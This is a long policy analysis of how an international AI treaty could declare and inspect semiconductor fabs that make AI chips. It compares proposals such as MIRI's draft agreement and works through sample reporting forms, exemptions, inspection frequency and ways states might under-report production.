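Nuclear latency produces many false alarms when used to predict which countries will build a bomb. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium without building one. But every country that did build a bomb first found a way to make enriched uranium or plutonium. A list of capable countries would therefore have included the future nuclear powers along with many countries that never armed, and inspectors would have needed evidence of activity to tell them apart.

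Chip fabs would probably produce an even higher proportion of false alarms than enrichment plants. Few countries need their own enrichment plant to generate electricity, so building one raises questions about motives. But phone companies buy hundreds of millions of advanced chips every year, which is reason enough to build a 5 nm fab. Owning one is therefore weak evidence that a country intends to leave an AI treaty, and that alone makes it less likely to provoke an attack.

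The research also suggests why some governments might resist declaring capacity. A state can gain influence if its rivals are unsure how quickly it could build up its forces, and a precise declaration would remove some of that uncertainty. A small figure might reassure its rivals, while a large one would give them a better estimate of what they faced, but they would still need a reason to believe the state would leave that capacity unused.

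## What do drafts of AI agreements propose, and can the two bases be combined?

So far, the detailed proposals for declaring AI chip production have come from researchers, and governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The two governments could exchange lists of their advanced fabs as another such measure, long before either was ready to admit inspectors.

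### Plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has written a complete treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the November 2025 draft, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of plants "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. The word "potentially" makes this a capability test, which on an ordinary reading covers a 5 nm fab that makes only phone processors. The body would also track new AI chips from fabrication until their installation in a declared data centre, so it would know output as well. But the article on chip production neither requires states to file a list of fabs nor specifies how the body would find out which plants qualify.

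The draft defines "advanced" chips as those made on a 28 nm process or newer, and it measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which it defines by TPP. The 28 nm threshold mostly affects sales to countries outside the agreement and does not by itself determine which fabs the body would monitor. That would depend on a still unwritten annex, which is meant to define AI chips, the plants that make them, the "relevant hardware", the stages of production and the monitoring methods. An operator would need most of these definitions to fill in a declaration.

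MIRI's own notes suggest that the annex would be hard to write. In its notes on definitions, MIRI concedes that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others, but in its notes on production it describes current AI chips as "easily differentiated" by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Both can be true, since an H100 differs greatly from a phone processor and a gaming chip lies somewhere between them. Groq's processor has no HBM, so it would not fit half of the description in the production notes.

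For data centres, the draft avoids the problem by requiring monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains. It would therefore cover 169 linked chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, although each chip is below the US limits. This does not help at a fab, because the chips there are not yet linked into clusters.

The draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Member states could normally sell each other AI chips, provided the technical body tracked them. Selling the equipment that makes them would require the consent of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. MIRI reasons that AI chips last only a few years, while a production line can go on supplying new ones. A shipment of 160,000 H100s adds to the buyer's stock once,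 but the model fab's accelerator line makes that many every month, or about 7.7 million over four years. MIRI is especially worried about a state that joins, builds up an AI chip industry and then withdraws.

However, the equipment rule has a gap. Machines for making other advanced chips could move freely between member states, but a lithography machine in a 5 nm phone-chip fab can also make AI chips. Unless the annex settles which rule applies to such machines, a state could import them to make phone processors and switch to AI chips later.

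Two other provisions blur the difference between output and capacity. The first would let the Council limit how many AI chips states make each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Its stated purpose is to prevent "accumulation of excess chip production capacity", but a state could obey a cap on AI chips and still add capacity by building more phone-chip fabs. Under the second, monitoring would end once an owner had repurposed a plant under the technical body's supervision. If going back to phone processors counted as repurposing, the plant would leave monitoring still able to make AI chips. To prevent this, the annex would have to require the owner to remove or disable equipment, as the IAEA does before it considers a nuclear plant decommissioned.

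Taiwan needs its own arrangement because its status is disputed and a system that left out its fabs would miss most of the world's AI chips. MIRI points out that Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### Counting chips, machines and floor space

Baker's 2023 scheme also combines the two bases, since states would report both AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker works through three ways of cheating:

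| Method of cheating | How inspectors might detect it |
|---|---|
| Declaring the machines but under-reporting the chips | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on purchases of materials; monitors at the gates |
| Hiding extra machines in a declared fab | Searches; comparison of the building with its declared layout; purchase records; monitors at the gates |
| Building a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; challenge inspections |

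Every row of the table includes purchases, because a fab needs machines, blank wafers and chemicals from outside suppliers regardless of what its owner reports. Baker describes the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, but says it is "not a policy suggestion".

The inspections that Wasil and colleagues propose start from output, but inspectors could also use the fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on that output. If the machines can handle at most 40,000 wafers a month, a report of 60,000 must be wrong. The bound can't show whether a report of 4,000 is true, so it is a weak check on a fab that makes mostly other chips. Wasil and colleagues also identify concealing manufacturing capability as the way to defeat such inspections, which is a reason to have states declare capability.

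Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and are not making or distributing chips without authorisation. Inspectors can check a claimed capacity only if someone has first claimed it, so the scheme presupposes a capability-based declaration. The inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees, and companies along the supply chain would document the storage and transfer of components.

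*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes another option, in which inspectors check that a fab makes only authorised designs. They could then spot an unauthorised chip just below a performance limit as easily as one above it. But a foundry may have hundreds of designs in production for dozens of customers, and someone would have to approve them all.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production, and three include fab inspections. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues includes both but does not propose a production cap. Only the MIRI draft and a 2025 proposal that Koopmanschap co-wrote propose one. The comparison has no separate category for declaring wafer capacity, and the proposals contain little about it.

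### Doubts about relying on fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason not to depend on fabs indefinitely. They think a state could not build a fab for frontier AI chips in secret today, because such a plant is too large and complex. But as developers learn to build dangerous AI systems with less computing capacity, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, and it would be easier to hide. They suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips to delay this. Even so, they expect hidden data centres to become unmanageable before hidden fabs do.

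On its first day, a production declaration would leave out the chips already made. Of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These last two groups total about 4.5 million chips, more than two years of the model fab's present output.

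*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip manufacturing will not stay concentrated in so few places indefinitely. That is an argument for listing fabs early, while the list is short.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is more optimistic about what a fab can contribute. It describes foundries as having "significant visibility into chip design" and proposes inferring chips' performance from the designs or by taking finished chips apart. BIS was less confident, because a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design. A treaty could override such contracts, but this would expose customers' designs. The same paper proposes working with the companies that sell chip-design software. This could help with monitoring a phone-chip fab, because its owner would need a new design before making AI chips, and work on that design might be the earliest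 sign of a switch.

Even under a ban on new AI chips, inspectors would need a list of the fabs capable of making them. MIRI considers such a ban as a fallback, and observes that somebody would still have to monitor the fabs to make sure they were making other chips. The count of new AI chips would become trivial, since the only acceptable figure would be zero.

### One form for both bases

A single form could serve both purposes. Suppose a treaty lists every fab that makes logic chips with non-planar transistors. The government files each fab's entry once, when the first of a few named machines arrives, and updates it when something changes. The entry gives the fab's location, its processes and the number of wafers it can start in a month.

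Each month the government also reports how many wafers the fab started for AI chips, how many AI chips were finished, and how many working dies are waiting for memory or packaging. An AI chip is one that meets the 2023 US limits, with no exclusion for gaming chips. The fab can have a product exempted by letting inspectors measure the dies and an independent laboratory test finished samples. The exemption covers only that product, so the fab stays on the list.

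The table shows one month's return for three invented 5 nm fabs. The mixed fab is the model fab from earlier, at a time when a quarter of its dies lack memory.

| Entry | Phone-chip fab | Mixed fab | Fab making chips just below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer capacity a month | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers started for AI chips | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| AI chips finished | 0 | 120,000 | 0 |
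| Working AI dies in storage, added this month | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Product claimed as exempt | Phone processors, TPP 300 | Phone processors, TPP 300 | Data-centre chips, TPP 1,500 |

The phone-chip fab has almost nothing to report, but the other parties learn that it exists and how large it is. Inspectors would find dies of about 100 square millimetres, and the laboratory would confirm that the chips' TPP is far below the limit. If the owner later started producing an AI design, it would have to report the wafers in that month's return, about four months before the first chips were finished.

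The mixed fab's return lists its 160,000 working AI dies separately from the 36,000 wafers that it could switch to AI chips. Checking that those wafers really carry phone processors is harder. If each holds 600 dies and 90 per cent work, they should yield about 19.4 million phone processors. If the fab secretly used 1,000 of the wafers for accelerators, it would gain 40,000 undeclared AI dies a month. Phone processor output would fall by 540,000, to 18.9 million, but the operator could claim that the yield had slipped from 90 to 87.5 per cent. Such a small change would be hard to disprove from sales records, so inspectors would do better to measure the dies on randomly chosen wafers.

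The third fab truthfully reports no AI chips in its return. But at 400 dies per wafer and a yield of 90 per cent, it makes 3.6 million chips a month with a combined TPP of 5.4 billion. That equals about 342,000 H100s, more than twice what the mixed fab makes from its accelerator wafers. Even allowing for the drawbacks of small chips, the form's exemption is too generous because it leaves this much computing capacity undeclared.

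Adding up the TPP of all exempt chips would not solve the problem, because the phone-chip fab's 21.6 million processors have a combined TPP of about 6.5 billion. That is more than the total for the third fab's chips, though nobody is likely to build a training cluster from phone processors. A middle band would work better. Chips with a TPP below 500 could be fully exempt, and the state would report the number and total TPP of chips made between 500 and the AI chip limit. The third fab's 3.6 million chips would then have to be reported. A designer could avoid reporting by lowering a chip's TPP to 499, but matching one H100 would then take 32 chips instead of 11 and require more packages and links. The band would probably also include some laptop and graphics processors, whose makers would have to file totals of little use to anyone.

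### How many visits the list would require

Baker roughly estimated that checking AI chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year at the time. The estimate does not include fabs, which would add to the cost.

Weekly visits to 20 advanced fabs would come to 1,040 a year. Exemptions could reduce the total to 320 if five of the 20 made AI chips and received weekly visits, while the other 15 had one every three months. Visits to memory and packaging plants would add to these totals. A treaty that listed fabs at 28 nm would cover many more sites, and weekly visits to 100 of them would come to 5,200 a year.

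Fewer visits are acceptable only if an operator can't remove the evidence between them. For data centres and storage sites, Baker suggests a minimum period between receiving chips and shipping them, so that inspectors can always find some to sample. A fab could likewise hold its finished wafers for three days. The mixed fab would then have to keep about 4,000 wafers, or 160 carriers, in a storeroom, which seems tolerable given that production takes three months.

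Companies could also build new fabs with inspection in mind. *An International Agreement* cites the IAEA's guidelines on designing nuclear plants so that inspections are easier and cheaper. In a fab this might mean sending every finished wafer through one exit with room for a camera. At existing fabs, inspectors would have to work with the exits already there.

### Yields and customers' orders

The combined form would reveal a fab's yield, the share of its dies that work, which neither basis would reveal alone. The mixed fab reports 4,000 accelerator wafers and 160,000 working dies, or 40 working dies per wafer. Anyone who knows that 60 such dies fit on a wafer can calculate that two-thirds of them work. Foundries rarely publish their yields, which affect their costs and what they can charge. Rivals could also learn from the monthly chip count how many accelerators a designer was receiving,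 perhaps months before the designer reported its sales to investors.

Each government could give its treaty partners one total for all its fabs, and only the inspecting body would see the figures for each plant. Aggregate reporting of this kind would protect a company that shares a country with several competitors of similar size. It would do little for TSMC, because Taiwan's total for AI chips would be close to TSMC's own. The parties could report annual totals instead, but they would then lose most of the early warning that monthly reports of wafer starts provide.

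The alternative is managed access, in which inspectors see sensitive material under agreed restrictions and record only what they need. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might get enough access to rule out a violation without learning the details of legitimate work. Their example is AI training, but the approach also suits wafers well. An inspector could choose a wafer carrier at random, watch an employee measure the dies, and record that none exceeded 200 square millimetres. The record needn't include the customer's name, the yield or a photograph of the circuit.

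Automation might reduce the exposure further. For sensitive data centres, MIRI's draft allows more technical monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The equivalent in a fab would be a camera that counts large dies and transmits only the number. Both sides would have to trust the camera, and the host would want to be sure it transmitted nothing else. The host would be less willing to accept instruments on the chip-making machines, because their data could reveal how the fab runs its process.

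Managed access cannot protect everything. An experienced engineer who visits a 3 nm fab every week will notice which machines it has and how they are arranged, even if the inspection record leaves this out. The parties could choose inspectors without ties to the chip industry, but those inspectors would be easier to fool.

### Who decides on an exemption

Disputes over exemptions would matter most if the treaty also capped production. Suppose a state may make two million AI chips a year, and its fab makes three million gaming chips whose status is in doubt. The state has broken the treaty if those count as AI chips, but can still make two million AI chips if they don't.

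Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could block an exemption for a Chinese product, and China could block a refusal to exempt it. The result would then depend on how the treaty treats a product while its status is undecided. Counting every doubtful chip, as the US presumption does with advanced logic chips from designers that BIS doesn't know, prevents a state from using a long dispute to avoid declaring production, but it also gives rivals a reason to object to every exemption.

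As a compromise, a state could report disputed chips in a separate column, outside the cap, while a laboratory tests them. The chips would count toward the cap if the state had not proved its case within, say, 90 days. Exemptions could also expire each year, since designers replace their products about that often. Neither measure would settle a dispute over disabled units, which a laboratory can't judge without the chip's design.

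### Splitting production between sites

Most reporting systems exempt facilities below a minimum size, which gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose the treaty doesn't list research lines that start fewer than 500 wafers a month. Ten lines starting 499 each could together make almost 200,000 processors a month at the model fab's yield, more than the mixed fab does. The simplest remedy is to apply the minimum to the combined wafer starts of all the small lines in a country.

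Splitting a fab is also expensive, because each line needs its own lithography, etching and deposition machines, some of which would stand idle much of the time. The owner of a data centre, by contrast, can divide it by moving servers to another building. The exemption for products would even encourage companies to concentrate their AI chip production, which would also be convenient for inspectors. A company with four fabs, for example, would have good reason to make all its AI chips in one, so that the other three received only occasional visits.

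A harder case is when several sites share the work on one wafer, as already happens with some of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. If each of two plants ran only half of a process, their government might argue that neither could make an AI chip. The treaty could close this loophole by requiring the site that starts a wafer to report it, and by listing every plant that adds a layer with non-planar transistors to a wafer or works on that wafer afterwards.

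The same rule would help when dies cross a border. If Taiwan reports the wafers and Malaysia reports the finished packages, the chips could appear in both countries' totals or in neither. The custody records that Scher and Thiergart propose would let inspectors match each package to the wafers it came from. Those records would also show every company that handled a customer's chips on the way.
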